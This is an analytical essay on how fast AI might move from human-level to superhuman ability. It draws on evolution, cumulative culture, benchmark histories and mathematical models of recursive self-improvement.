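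Much of the variation in human intelligence could be of this kind. Every generation brings new harmful mutations, and natural selection gradually removes them. Some people carry more of them than others, so people would differ in ability no matter how hard it is to improve on the best human brain. A weak AI, by contrast, has no finished design that repairs could restore.

Grace's objection is convincing against the claim that the village idiot and Einstein are close together in intelligence. It doesn't weaken the other half of the argument, which compares chimpanzees with humans, because a healthy chimpanzee differs from a human in design and is not just a human with defects.

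The range of human performance may also be wider than Yudkowsky's diagram suggests. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* cites a 1957 finding that the most productive researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least. In one year of the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for university students, a third of the entrants scored zero while someone scored 100. *How broad is the human cognitive spectrum* argues that at many mental tasks the median practitioner is closer to a beginner than to the best. The psychologist David Wechsler came to nearly the opposite conclusion in *The Range of Human Capacities* (1935). He compared the best and worst of a thousand people on abilities that have natural units, such as running speed, and usually found a ratio of only two or three.

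These results don't really conflict. A runner who is 2 per cent faster than everyone else wins every race, and a mathematician who is slightly better at each step of a long proof may be the only one who can finish it. A small difference in ability can therefore produce a huge difference in results. A small improvement would take AI from useful to extraordinary, but only if its abilities resembled a human's at each step.

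### Cumulative culture

The main rival explanation for human success is cumulative culture, knowledge that people pass on and add to until nobody could have invented it alone. Joseph Henrich, who studies human evolution at Harvard, defends it in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). One of his examples is the Burke and Wills expedition, which ran out of food in the Australian interior in 1861. The explorers ate nardoo, a fern that local Aboriginal people relied on, but skipped some of the steps that make it safe. They grew weaker although their stomachs were full, and both leaders died. They were intelligent men with large brains, but they couldn't work out in a few weeks a recipe that other people had developed over many generations.

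In *The Cultural Origins of Human Cognition* (1999), the psychologist Michael Tomasello argues that six million years is too short for evolution to have produced separate adaptations for toolmaking, mathematics and everything else that only humans do. He proposes that evolution produced one new social ability, which let people learn from one another much more faithfully. Culture then acted as a ratchet, since each generation could keep what the last had found and add to it.

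The timing fits this explanation. *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old and farming about 12,000, so people with brains much like ours spent most of their history as hunter-gatherers, with far less power over other species than we have today. If a better brain had been enough, cities should have appeared much sooner.

In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007), Esther Herrmann, Josep Call and colleagues gave the same set of tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. Some tests were about the physical world, such as tracking a hidden reward, judging quantities or using a tool. Others were about learning from people, communicating with them and understanding what they wanted.

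| | Physical tasks solved | Social tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 68% | 74% |
| Chimpanzees | 68% | 36% |
| Orangutans | 59% | 33% |

The children were ahead only on the social tasks. If humans simply had more general intelligence, the children should have been ahead on the physical tasks too. David Leavens, Kim Bard and William Hopkins have criticised the comparison because the tester was always human, so only the children were interacting with their own species. The result also applies only to toddlers. Older children, who have more mature brains and several more years of culture, are far better than chimpanzees at physical problems too.

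Lewis Dean, Rachel Kendal and colleagues tested the ratchet in *Identification of the Social and Cognitive Processes Underlying Human Cumulative Culture* (2012). They gave groups of chimpanzees, capuchin monkeys and nursery-school children a puzzle box with three stages, each building on the one before and giving a better reward. After 30 hours, one of 33 chimpanzees had reached the third stage, and no capuchin reached it in 53 hours. The children had only two and a half hours, but in five of their eight groups at least two children reached the third stage. The children showed each other what to do, copied each other and shared their sticker rewards, while the chimpanzees did almost none of this. The children who received the most help got furthest.

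More recent work has made chimpanzees look somewhat better at learning from each other. Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues, in *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate* (2024), gave 66 chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Zambia a machine that dispensed peanuts. To work it, they had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a drawer, hold it open and put the ball inside. None solved this in three months. The researchers then trained one chimpanzee in each of the two groups, and over the next three months 14 others picked up the skill. Later that year, in *Population connectivity shapes the distribution and complexity of chimpanzee cumulative culture*, Cassandra Gunasekaram and colleagues compared 35 wild chimpanzee sites. Behaviours that require a set of tools tended to occur in populations that genetic evidence linked through past migration, as one would expect if the techniques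 had spread between groups.

Chimpanzees can learn things they wouldn't invent, and may even accumulate a little culture. Humans may differ from them only in degree, but a difference of degree can still cross a threshold. If each generation adds 5 per cent to what its group knows but forgets 20 per cent, knowledge shrinks until only the easily reinvented parts are left. If it forgets only 2 per cent, knowledge grows by 3 per cent a generation and increases a thousandfold in about 234 generations, or nearly 6,000 years. A modest improvement in copying could explain why humans are so much more powerful than chimpanzees despite having similar brains, and why the difference took so long to appear.

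Culture can't be the whole explanation either. In the late 1940s Keith and Catherine Hayes raised a chimpanzee called Viki in their home and trained her intensively to speak, but she learned only about four words. Poor vocal control explains part of this, and other chimpanzees have since learned more than a hundred signs, but none has learned to read a book or teach a class. A mind needs the right design to make use of a culture. This is consistent with both Yudkowsky's view that a small design change made the difference and Henrich's view that the change was useful only because there was a culture to learn from.

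### An AI that has already read the library

If culture explains most of the gap between chimpanzees and humans, AI can't repeat the human jump in the same form. Humans went from almost no accumulated knowledge to a great deal. Language models were trained on much of what humans have written while they were still far below human level, so there is no other body of writing that large for them to learn from when they reach it.

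The cultural explanation also implies that humanity dominates chimpanzees because it has a civilisation that they can't join. An individual human isn't much of a threat to them. An AI slightly better than a human scientist would at first be another contributor to that civilisation, and everyone else could use its discoveries. This supports Hanson's view that gains will spread, but the argument would no longer apply if a million copies of an AI built up knowledge that they shared only with one another. Humans would then be more like the chimpanzees, although they would still own the buildings that housed the AI and could read the notes its copies shared.

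But AI could also be much better at culture than people, because every copy of a model starts with all the model's skills. In the example above, the 234 generations took nearly 6,000 years because each lasted 25 years. At a month each they would take about 20 years, and at a day each less than eight months. They would fit within a week only if each lasted no more than about 43 minutes. An AI that gained more than 3 per cent in each generation would need fewer of them.

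Present systems are well short of this. A language model's weights normally stay fixed between training runs, so what one copy learns reaches the others through written notes, new tools or the next round of training. Notes can be shared quickly but can't convey everything a training run can. And even a million copies couldn't have worked out how to prepare nardoo without somebody to taste the result.

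### How long AI took to cross the human range

The prediction that AI will pass quickly from ordinary to outstanding human ability has had several tests.

| Ability | Starting level | Start | AI passes the best humans | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner | 1957 | 2006 | 49 years |
| Chess on personal computers | Slightly above average | 1984 | 2005 | 21 years |
| Go | Beginner | before 1987 | 2017 | more than 30 years |
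| Image recognition | Untrained person | 2012 | 2015 | 3 years |
| Mathematics | Doctoral student in another field | 2022 | 2026 | about 4 years |

The first chess figure comes from AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), which measures playing strength by Elo rating. A beginner has about 800 points, an average player 1500 and the best human on record 2882. IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov in a match in 1997, but the top program didn't have a higher rating than the top human until 2006. Starting from a beginner makes the range wide, and an average player is a fairer match for Yudkowsky's village idiot. Progress from that level still took two decades. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* puts the best personal-computer program at 1631 points in 1984 and past human level by 2005.

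How quickly AI crossed the human range in Go depends on the starting point. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) counts more than thirty years from beginner level to the best player in the world. *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (Slate Star Codex, 2017) notes that AI took about six months to go from its first win against a professional to defeating Lee Sedol. AlphaGo Zero later covered the whole range in a few days of training, but only after people had spent decades learning how to build it.

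Image recognition fits Yudkowsky's picture better. The usual test allows five guesses at what a photograph shows and counts an answer as right if any of them is correct. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), AI needed more than 14 years to match an untrained person and only three more to beat a trained one. The human benchmarks are weak, because five volunteers set the untrained level and a single person who had practised set the trained level, with an error rate of 5.1 per cent. A professional would presumably have done better.

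Mathematics now provides the most impressive case. On MATH, a set of competition problems, a computer science doctoral student scored 40 per cent and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad scored 90. Google's Minerva model scored about 50 per cent in June 2022, and OpenAI's o1 scored about 95 per cent on a sample of the problems in September 2024. AI took two more years to reach research mathematics. According to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026), OpenAI announced in May 2026 that a language model had for the first time settled a fairly well-known open question, the Erdős unit distance conjecture. Six months later, on 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. The proof is 17 million lines long in Lean,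 a language that lets a computer verify every step, and independent mathematicians confirmed it with several proof checkers the next day.

Few people had expected this. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently guessed that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Williams also reports that a panel of expert forecasters gave a 10 per cent chance that anyone would solve another of the Millennium problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis, by the end of the year. Experts had badly overestimated the gap between good research mathematics and the very best, just as Yudkowsky said people do with Einstein. Even so, AI took more than four years to get from the doctoral student to the Riemann hypothesis, and the final stretch took six months with a human mathematician still involved.

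A broader measure gives a similar length of time. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, put AI models and tests on a single scale of difficulty. In 2026 the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab added human scores to the technical and scientific tests. By its estimate, AI passed average people in late 2022, skilled generalists in early 2024 and experts in their own fields in 2025, and would pass the top performers around October 2027, about five years after it passed average people. Experts scored 2.54, as far above the average person (0.55) as they were below the top performers (4.53), which looks more like Hofstadter's version of the diagram than Yudkowsky's.

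The positions of the human groups are uncertain because most rest on only two to four test results. The researchers also had to remove eight tests of a kind that is easy for people and hard for AI. With those tests included, average people ranked above the experts, an absurd result that comes partly from gaps in the data. But it also supports Hanson's doubt that a single number can summarise an AI's abilities. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* extends that doubt to minds in general.

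An AI can also take longer to pass through the human range because its worst skills have to be fixed first. Chess programs could calculate short sequences of moves better than any person long before they could beat the world champion in a match, because their judgement of long-term plans improved more slowly. Chimpanzees and humans have similar brains, so they probably have similar weaknesses, but an AI can be weak at things every human does well.

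Yudkowsky acknowledged part of this in a 2023 interview with Patel, when he said that GPT-4 was already staying in a "weird, near-human space" for longer than he had pictured. Three and a half years later, its successors have produced some of the best mathematics in the world, but companies still employ people for ordinary office work.

### Hours or years

One could try to forecast AI progress from the comparison with chimpanzees by scaling evolution's timeline to that of AI research. The human line has been separate for about six million years, a small fraction of the history of life. Going from chimpanzee-level to human-level AI would take the same fraction of the roughly 70 years of AI research.

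| Evolution's starting point | Fraction of the time since then | Same fraction of 70 years |
|---|---|---|
| First life, 3.8 billion years ago | 0.16% | 6 weeks |
| First animals, 600 million years ago | 1% | 8 months |
| First mammals, 200 million years ago | 3% | 2 years |

The answer depends almost entirely on the starting point, and there is no good reason to think a year of AI research corresponds to any particular number of years of evolution. The calculation also can't be used to estimate the time from the village idiot to Einstein, since people of both kinds are born in every generation.

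A figure of hours might come from scaling the timeline of evolution to that of AI research. If all 3.8 billion years of evolution correspond to 70 years of research, the 12,000 years since the first farms correspond to about two hours. But human progress in those 12,000 years came from culture, with hardly any change to the brain, and AI has already learned from most of the written record of that period.

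The comparison is good evidence that the human level is not a natural stopping point, and that a small improvement in a mind can matter enormously once it lets knowledge build up. *My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* describes evolution as "small but positive evidence" for abrupt progress, even if evolution was not selecting for general ability, and that seems about right. The record of AI is better evidence about speed, and it suggests that crossing the range of human ability takes years. But people did most of the research behind that record. An AI that did the research itself could go faster. How much faster depends on how long each round of improvement takes, and the history of apes provides no evidence about that.

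## What evolution could not do and designers can

Natural selection produced the human brain by a crude method in which genes changed at random and the changes that helped their carriers leave more descendants became common. Yudkowsky argues that if this could turn apes into humans in a few million years, a designer who understands the problem should get further in much less time. His argument depends on what held evolution back and on whether AI developers face the same obstacles.

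At least three separate obstacles limited evolution. Natural selection rarely assembles several changes that help only in combination. It favors traits that help individuals, so it only weakly favors abilities that mostly benefit a group, such as teaching and sharing knowledge. And separate species can't exchange innovations, so improvements in early humans never reached chimpanzees.

### Two mutations that are useless alone

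In a population of a million microbes that reproduce by dividing and never mix their genes, a particular mutation that occurs once in 100 million births appears about once every 100 generations. Even if it helps its carriers leave 1 per cent more offspring, it will usually vanish, because the first few carriers can die by bad luck. Only about 2 per cent of such mutations spread through the population, so the expected wait for one that does is 100 ÷ 0.02 = 5,000 generations.

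Now suppose the microbes need two mutations, each of which does nothing without the other. A microbe with one of them has no advantage, and its descendants will probably die out before any of them gets the other. Ochs and Desai (2015), in *The competition between simple and complex evolutionary trajectories in asexual populations*, use a formula for the chance that the second mutation arrives in time and then spreads:

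2 × √(mutation rate × advantage of the pair) = 2 × √(0.00000001 × 0.01) = 0.00002

This is one chance in 50,000. Either mutation can come first, so a new lineage with one of them starts about every 50 generations, and the expected wait is 50 × 50,000 = 2.5 million generations. The wait is far longer if having only one mutation is slightly harmful.

| What the microbes need | Expected wait |
|---|---|
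| One useful mutation | 5,000 generations |
| Two mutations, each useless alone | 2.5 million generations |
| Two mutations, each costing 1 per cent of offspring alone | 2.5 billion generations |

A programmer who suspects that two changes will work well together can make both in an afternoon.

Durrett and Schmidt (2008), in *Waiting for two mutations*, did a similar calculation for real animals. They considered a pair of mutations, one that disables a switch controlling a gene and another that creates a new switch. They estimated that a few million years would be enough in fruit flies, but that humans, whose populations have been much smaller, would need more than 100 million.

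These waits are for one particular pair of mutations. If any of a thousand pairs would do, the first will arrive about a thousand times sooner. Sexual reproduction can also bring together mutations from different individuals, although it can separate them again. Ochs and Desai found that when either a small immediate gain or a better pair of mutations could evolve, medium-sized populations were more likely than small or large ones to evolve the immediate gain, even if it led to a dead end. Evolution still produced eyes and wings, mostly through intermediate forms that were themselves useful.

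### Bacteria that learned to eat citrate

In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski started twelve populations of the gut bacterium *E. coli* from a single ancestor. He fed them a little glucose in a liquid that also contained citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't use as food when oxygen is present. Any bacterium that could use the citrate would have had an untouched food supply, yet for more than 30,000 generations none evolved the ability. Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski reported in 2008 that one population could use it by generation 31,500.

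The ability to use citrate might have needed a single, extremely rare mutation, or an ordinary mutation that worked only after earlier changes. Lenski's laboratory had frozen samples every 500 generations, so the researchers could replay evolution from different points in the population's past. If one rare mutation were the whole explanation, the starting point should have made no difference. But no citrate users appeared among 8.4 trillion cells of the original ancestor, or among 9 trillion cells grown from samples of the first 15,000 generations. Later samples were significantly more likely to evolve the ability, and the researchers concluded that some change by generation 20,000 had made it easier to evolve.

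A decade later, still only one of the twelve populations could use citrate, Leon, D'Alton and colleagues reported in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (2018). They concluded that this population also had to keep its potential to evolve the ability until there was less competition from other improvements.

The experiment is good evidence that a valuable ability can take a very long time to evolve when it depends on earlier changes. Those changes may have spread because they helped in some other way, so this isn't a pure case of two mutations that are useless alone. The long wait also depended on which traits Lenski's conditions favored. In 2016 Dustin Van Hofwegen, Carolyn Hovde and Scott Minnich grew *E. coli* with citrate as almost the only food, and bacteria that could use it appeared in as few as twelve generations.

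### What Yudkowsky infers from human evolution

Yudkowsky's 2008 dialogue *Surprised by Brains* takes place before humans have achieved anything. A believer and a sceptic have watched life evolve but have never seen intelligence. The believer predicts that hominids with language will design complex machines within centuries, which takes evolution hundreds of thousands of years. The sceptic replies that animals have had brains for hundreds of millions of years without doing this. The believer explains that hominids will be faster because abstraction lets a mind examine a few designs and infer which untried ones are promising.

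A reader asked Yudkowsky how the story was not a surface analogy. He agreed that it was one, and said that if it proved anything, "the debate would have just ended". He wanted to show how absurd a correct forecast could have sounded. Another reader replied that the story makes a radical change seem possible but doesn't make it probable.

Yudkowsky argues in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that improvements to hominid brains did not become drastically harder to find. Evolution did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as from the earlier *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. The brain uses about 20 per cent of the body's energy, so if extra thinking had stopped being worth much, a more efficient brain design would have led to smaller brains that used less energy. Hominid brains grew instead. And if each advance had been far harder to find than the last,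 other apes should have partly caught up, just as many species have become poisonous without any one getting far ahead of the rest.

Yudkowsky then notes that freely rotating wheels are very efficient but extremely rare in living things, because half a wheel is no use. An engineer can imagine the whole wheel before making any of it. He concludes that each stage in the development of intelligence should be no harder for engineers than it was for natural selection, although evolution has a long head start. He would be astonished if engineers took eighty years to build an AI equal to *Homo erectus* and another ninety to reach modern humans.

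AI has not followed the path that evolution took closely enough to test this prediction. Language models could write essays and computer programs before robots could move around a kitchen as well as a small child, and no stage of AI has resembled *Homo erectus*.

There is also a problem with using time to measure how hard the improvements were. As hominids did more with their brains, more of the competition among them probably depended on intelligence. If selection for intelligence became ten times as strong and brains improved only twice as fast, each unit of selection produced a fifth as much improvement as before.

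Yudkowsky responds to this possibility with population genetics. A mutation that gives an advantage s has a chance of about 2s of spreading, and takes about 2 ln(N) ÷ s generations to spread through a population of N. With a 3 per cent advantage and a population of 500,000, this is 875 generations. Evolution would have almost stopped if the advantages had become tiny, but they could have become much smaller before that happened. A mutation with a 0.1 per cent advantage takes about 26,000 generations, or roughly 650,000 years for humans, and many mutations can spread at the same time. The benefit of each mutation could therefore have fallen thirtyfold during the six million years since the split from chimpanzees without stopping human evolution.

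Nobody knows how large an advantage foresight gives designers over evolution. In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) estimated that simulating a billion years of evolving nervous systems in one year would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations a second. The fastest supercomputer of the time managed about 10¹⁶. A designer could reduce the computation greatly by selecting directly for intelligence and not repeating mutations that always kill, but Shulman and Bostrom could not say whether the reduction would be a factor of 10⁵, 10¹⁰ or 10²⁵. The inefficiency of evolution therefore supports the claim that designers can be faster, but we can't use it to determine whether a takeoff would last a week or a decade.

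### We see only the lineage that succeeded

Even if intelligence evolves on only one planet in a vast number, every species that asks how easily it evolves lives on a planet where it did. Shulman and Bostrom point out that evolution's success on Earth is therefore weaker evidence than it seems for the claim that intelligence is easy to produce.

Timing helps to answer this objection. Suppose many burglars each have five hours to open five locks, every one of which normally takes far longer than that. A few will succeed by luck, and on average they will have spent about the same time on each lock, even if one lock is ten times as hard as another. If life on Earth had to pass several very improbable steps, we should likewise expect long gaps between them. With five such steps spread at random over four billion years, the chance that a particular one took six million years or less is under 1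 per cent. Yudkowsky therefore argues that the last stretch, from ape to human, was probably not one of them.

This is a good answer to the claim that the last stretch was almost impossible, but it doesn't rule out moderate luck. Suppose a hundred lineages of clever animals each had a 1 per cent chance of continuing to human intelligence. We would expect about one to succeed, and its descendants would find steady progress in their ancestors' skulls, a record that leaves out the other 99 lineages. Chimpanzees, elephants and parrots had the same few million years as our ancestors, and their lineages are better evidence of how often brain improvement stalls.

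Unlike evolution, AI developers can abandon a design that has stalled and copy one that hasn't. But they can't use the hominid record to predict which designs will stall.

### What evolution was selecting for

Christiano accepts that humans became powerful abruptly by evolutionary standards, but he doesn't expect AI to do the same. In "Takeoff Speeds" he argued that chimpanzee evolution was not mainly selecting for technology, science or the accumulation of culture. Simple changes might have made chimpanzees much better at these things, but such changes would have spread only if they helped individuals leave more descendants.

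Natural selection can favour teaching within families, but it barely favours traditions that would make a whole species more powerful. Suppose a gene makes an animal a keen teacher, so that it has 1 per cent fewer offspring and each of twenty neighbours has half a per cent more. The group gains ten times what the teacher loses. But if the neighbours are unrelated, those without the gene get the benefit without the loss, so the gene becomes rarer. It can spread if the neighbours are relatives, because they may carry it too. In this example they need a relatedness above 0.1, and first cousins have 0.125.

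Christiano argues that evolution can change a trait very quickly if it had not previously been selected for. But AI developers will be aiming at usefulness all along. They will already have found the simple changes that make AI more useful, so few will be left when AI approaches the human level. The citrate experiments illustrate this on a small scale. Bacteria took more than 30,000 generations to evolve the ability to eat citrate when they mostly lived on something else, and about a dozen when they had little else to eat.

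### Ngo's critique

The AI researcher Richard Ngo called this the changing selection pressures argument and examined it in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020). He first considered whether simple changes would have made chimpanzees much better at accumulating culture, and put the chance at about 50 per cent. Perhaps advanced culture isn't very useful to an animal that lacks other abilities. If each learner has a 90 per cent chance of copying a skill correctly, the skill survives for about ten learners. At 95 per cent it survives for about twenty, and at 99 per cent for about a hundred. Steady improvement in copying can therefore make culture suddenly more valuable, even if selection has favoured culture from the start, and AI could have similar thresholds.

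A commenter replied that some skills are much easier to copy than others. A group might be able to pass on simple fishing techniques before it could pass on house-building, so the number of skills it passes on could still rise gradually. Ngo thought this was a good point, but added that accurate copying probably matters more when some skills build on others.

Ngo's second question was whether people will continually pursue every simple but powerful improvement to AI, and he put the chance at only 30 per cent. Researchers neglected neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised an early version in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*. Ngo doubted that anyone who had watched chimpanzees but had never seen cultural learning would have predicted how much it could help them. AI researchers may be in a similar position. They write the training program, but training produces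 most of the network's details, which they don't understand well. They can also train only for what they can measure, which may differ from what they want. Computers keep improving while researchers overlook an idea, so it may have a much larger effect when somebody finally tries it.

Another commenter thought this missed Christiano's main point, which is about what is being selected for rather than how skilled the selector is. Even a designer as clumsy as evolution should make gradual progress in usefulness if it always keeps the more useful system. Ngo responded with a thought experiment in which people breed monkeys for whatever traits bring the monkeys closest to building a technological civilisation. The commenter expected the monkeys' progress to be much smoother than ours was, while Ngo leaned slightly towards thinking it would still be abrupt.

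AI researchers have since found at least one improvement of the sort Ngo had in mind. In 2022 Takeshi Kojima and colleagues added the words "Let's think step by step" to arithmetic questions for a version of GPT-3, and its score on one test rose from about 18 per cent to 79 per cent. The model itself was unchanged, so its developers had already built this ability without knowing how to use it. But the improvement did not give one company a lasting lead or suddenly transform the economy. Models that reason at length before answering became much better over the next few years through further work.

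Ngo acknowledged that AI's usefulness might rise smoothly even if its abilities don't, because people can do the parts of a job that an AI can't, whereas an animal has to do everything itself to survive. This effect weakens as AI takes over whole jobs, including AI research. Ngo's critique shows that developers can miss large gains, so a jump remains possible. But human evolution still isn't strong evidence for one, because Christiano's explanation of it is at least as plausible as Yudkowsky's.

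### Which of these limits apply to AI

Gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network, resembles evolution in that it proceeds by small local steps. The program measures the network's error on some examples and works out which small change to each of the network's adjustable numbers would reduce that error. It then makes these changes and repeats the process. It cannot plan a change that makes the network worse now but much better later.

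Training is still much less limited than the microbes. Suppose a tiny network multiplies two adjustable numbers, and the right answer is 1. If both numbers are exactly zero, changing either one alone has no effect, like two mutations that are useless without each other, so training never starts. But if both start at 0.01, a small increase in either helps very slightly, and each increase makes the next more effective. With a typical step size, the product gets most of the way to 1 in about thirty steps. This is partly why researchers start networks with small random numbers.

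Researchers can also make changes that gradient descent can't. They can replace a network's whole design, combine two techniques that failed separately, or return to an idea that everyone abandoned decades ago. But a large training run is very expensive, so companies have good reason to make modest changes to a method that already works. A company in a close race may choose a small, certain gain over a better design that would take two years to produce results, much as a medium-sized population does in Ochs and Desai's model.

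The limit on passing on knowledge has partly disappeared. Quintin Pope's 2023 essay *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* describes how most animals learn a great deal during their lives but lose it all when they die, so that only slight changes in the balance of genes reach the next generation. Humans greatly reduced this loss through culture, and their progress suddenly sped up. A neural network keeps what it learns in training, and its makers can copy the network as often as they like, so Pope doesn't expect AI to repeat this particular jump.

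But AI agents still lose much of what they learn at work, since only their notes and later training runs pass it on. If someone finds a good way to train a model continuously on everything its copies learn, AI progress could speed up for much the same reason that human progress did. Most of the leading companies would like to do this, so they are less likely to overlook it for long.

In reply to "Surprised by Brains," Hanson asked what would stop innovations from spreading among AIs as they have among people. Yudkowsky answered that AIs might trade improvements among themselves, but a human could not install a better cortex. The barrier that keeps species from sharing innovations may therefore be weak between AI companies, whose ideas already leak to rivals, but remain strong between AIs and people.

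Human engineers have been free of most of evolution's limits since AI research began. They could plan ahead, combine ideas and copy one another, yet they still needed about seventy years to reach today's systems. Freedom from those limits therefore does not by itself imply a takeoff in weeks. Yudkowsky expected early AIs to be better than natural selection but worse than human engineers at reaching new designs, with only more advanced AIs surpassing the engineers.

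## How fast self-improvement can compound

Once AIs can do AI research as well as engineers, the speed of a takeoff depends on how much each improvement shortens the wait for the next. Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of machine learning, modelled this in 1985. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives a simplified version. Suppose artificial researchers take two years to double the speed of computers. Because they run on those computers, each doubling also halves the time the next one takes, as in Christiano's example:

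2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

By the end of the fourth year, the computers in the model are infinitely fast.

Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, assumed that human researchers double the computing power a dollar buys every four years, and that this falls to two years once artificial researchers are as numerous as human ones. If one year's spending buys an artificial workforce the size of the whole computer science community, the modelled workforce becomes infinite after 4.6 years. With a tenth of that budget it takes 11.1 years, and with a hundredth 21.5 years. Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations stop being valid before that point, but he thought the artificial workforce could very likely grow at least a hundredfold within the 11 years of the second case.

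He also assumed that the same research workforce always takes the same time to double computing power. In fact, chip makers have needed more and more researchers to keep up their usual pace, so a realistic model has to allow for ideas getting harder to find.

### The research equation

Economists often describe research with an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995. For AI it becomes:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

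- A is the efficiency of AI software, and dA/dt is the speed at which it rises. When A doubles, the same chips can do twice as much work.
- L is the amount of research labour.
- δ (delta) is a constant that reflects how productive each researcher is.
- λ (lambda) reflects how well researchers work in parallel. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.5, that takes four times as many.
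- β (beta) reflects how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, a fixed workforce's percentage rate of progress halves each time A quadruples.

With human researchers, A keeps growing at a steady percentage rate only if companies keep hiring. Full automation changes this, because a company can run more AI researchers on the same chips whenever its software becomes more efficient. If C is the company's computing power, its research workforce (in suitable units) is L = CA. Putting this into the equation gives:

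dA/dt = δ × (CA)^λ × A^(1−β) = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

The exponent of A is now p = 1 + λ − β. If the stock of chips stays fixed, each doubling of A multiplies its percentage growth rate by 2^(p−1). Each doubling therefore takes longer than the last if p is below 1, the same time if p is 1, and less time if p is above 1.

Most estimates are instead of the returns to research effort, r = λ/β. Both r and p are above 1 exactly when λ is larger than β, but their values usually differ. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, r is 1.5 and p is 1.2. Progress speeds up only if r is above 1, and the difference between λ and β determines how quickly it speeds up. Ord writes r for the exponent called p here, whereas Chan and colleagues use r for λ/β.

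The equation includes the number of researchers but not their intelligence. Ord therefore calls the result a labour explosion, and regards it as something of a lower bound because AIs could also work on becoming more intelligent. But the result could also be too high, since even an infinite number of copies of GPT-2, the 2019 language model, would have achieved very little.

### How long until infinity

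The equation also gives the time left before A becomes infinite. Let D be the current doubling time, meaning the time A would take to double if it kept growing at its present percentage rate. That rate is ln 2 ÷ D, where ln 2 is about 0.693. When p is above 1, we can add up the time that every further gain in A takes:

time left = ∫ dA ÷ (dA/dt) = 1 ÷ ((p − 1) × growth rate) = D ÷ ((p − 1) × ln 2)

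For a takeoff with p = 1.5 to finish in a week, the doubling time D must start at 7 × 0.5 × 0.693, or about 2.4 days. The table gives the starting doubling time for other cases.

| Time until the model reaches infinity | p = 1.2 | p = 1.5 | p = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 23 hours | 2.4 days | 4.9 days |
| One month | 4.2 days | 10 days | 21 days |
| One year | 7 weeks | 4 months | 8 months |

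Chan and colleagues estimate that the current doubling time is roughly 4.5 months, counting only software improvements that make training more efficient. This is close to the doubling time required for a one-year takeoff if p is 1.5. A one-week takeoff would require progress about 56 times as fast as it is now.

If progress follows the same equation from today's doubling time, it takes more than a year to reach the final week, and software becomes about 3,200 times as efficient along the way. By then, the AI is probably already far above human level. Anyone inside the company who tracked the doubling time would see it shrink by about eight hours every day.

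The warning could be much shorter if automation arrived all at once. Chan and colleagues think a company's chips could run millions of AI researchers. If these replaced the company's thousands of human researchers overnight, the equation implies that progress would be about 32 times as fast with λ at 0.5, and a thousand times as fast with λ at 1. The equation can therefore give Yudkowsky's timescale of days.

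Such an overnight switch has two problems. As Christiano argued, part of the speed-up should arrive before full automation. The equation also puts no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once. Ho and Whitfill (2025) point out in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that even an unlimited number of brilliant researchers couldn't make infinite progress in five minutes, because they would have to run experiments and wait for the results, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones.

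Warning signs can also be hard to read. Suppose some measure of AI ability grows by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next and 30 per cent the month after. Ord notes that if this pattern continues, growth keeps getting faster but the measure never reaches infinity at any date, even though the early figures suggest it will. The distinction matters less in practice than in mathematics, since twelve months of this pattern would still multiply the measure by about 310.

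Some measures would go to infinity without much happening. For example, the average time a system works before it makes a mistake becomes infinite when the system stops making mistakes on the tasks in the test, even if it remains incompetent at everything else. Ord says that a widely used measure from the evaluation group METR, the length of the tasks an AI can complete, behaves similarly.

### The time each generation takes

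In the smooth equation, every improvement starts to help at once, but in practice a better training method speeds up research only after somebody has used it to train a better model. Ord therefore treats self-improvement as a series of rounds and calls the length of a round the generation time. Feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker 30 metres apart also comes in rounds, but each lasts only about a tenth of a second.

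Ord proves that growth in rounds can reach infinity by a fixed date only if infinitely many rounds fit in before it. The rounds must therefore shrink towards zero fast enough that their total length stays finite. Solomonoff's rounds of 2, 1, ½, ¼ years and so on add up to four years. Rounds of 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ years and so on also shrink towards zero, but too slowly. Their total passes four years at the 31st round and ten years after about 12,000 rounds, and it grows without limit.

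The size of the improvements hardly affects whether A becomes infinite in finite time. If generation times shrink as 1/n (where n is the number of the round), A never does, even if every round multiplies it by 2 to the power of A. If they shrink very slightly faster, as 1/n^1.01, A does become infinite, even when round n adds only 1/n to it. A short doubling time isn't enough to make A infinite in finite time, because a company could get one from enormous improvements that each take three months.

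But a takeoff doesn't need an infinite gain. Suppose every round takes three months, and the first doubles A, the second multiplies it by 4, the third by 16 and the fourth by 256. After a year, A has risen by a factor of about 33,000. Ord's theorem rules out only an infinite gain in this case. Whether a takeoff could happen in weeks depends on how many rounds it needs and how short they can be.

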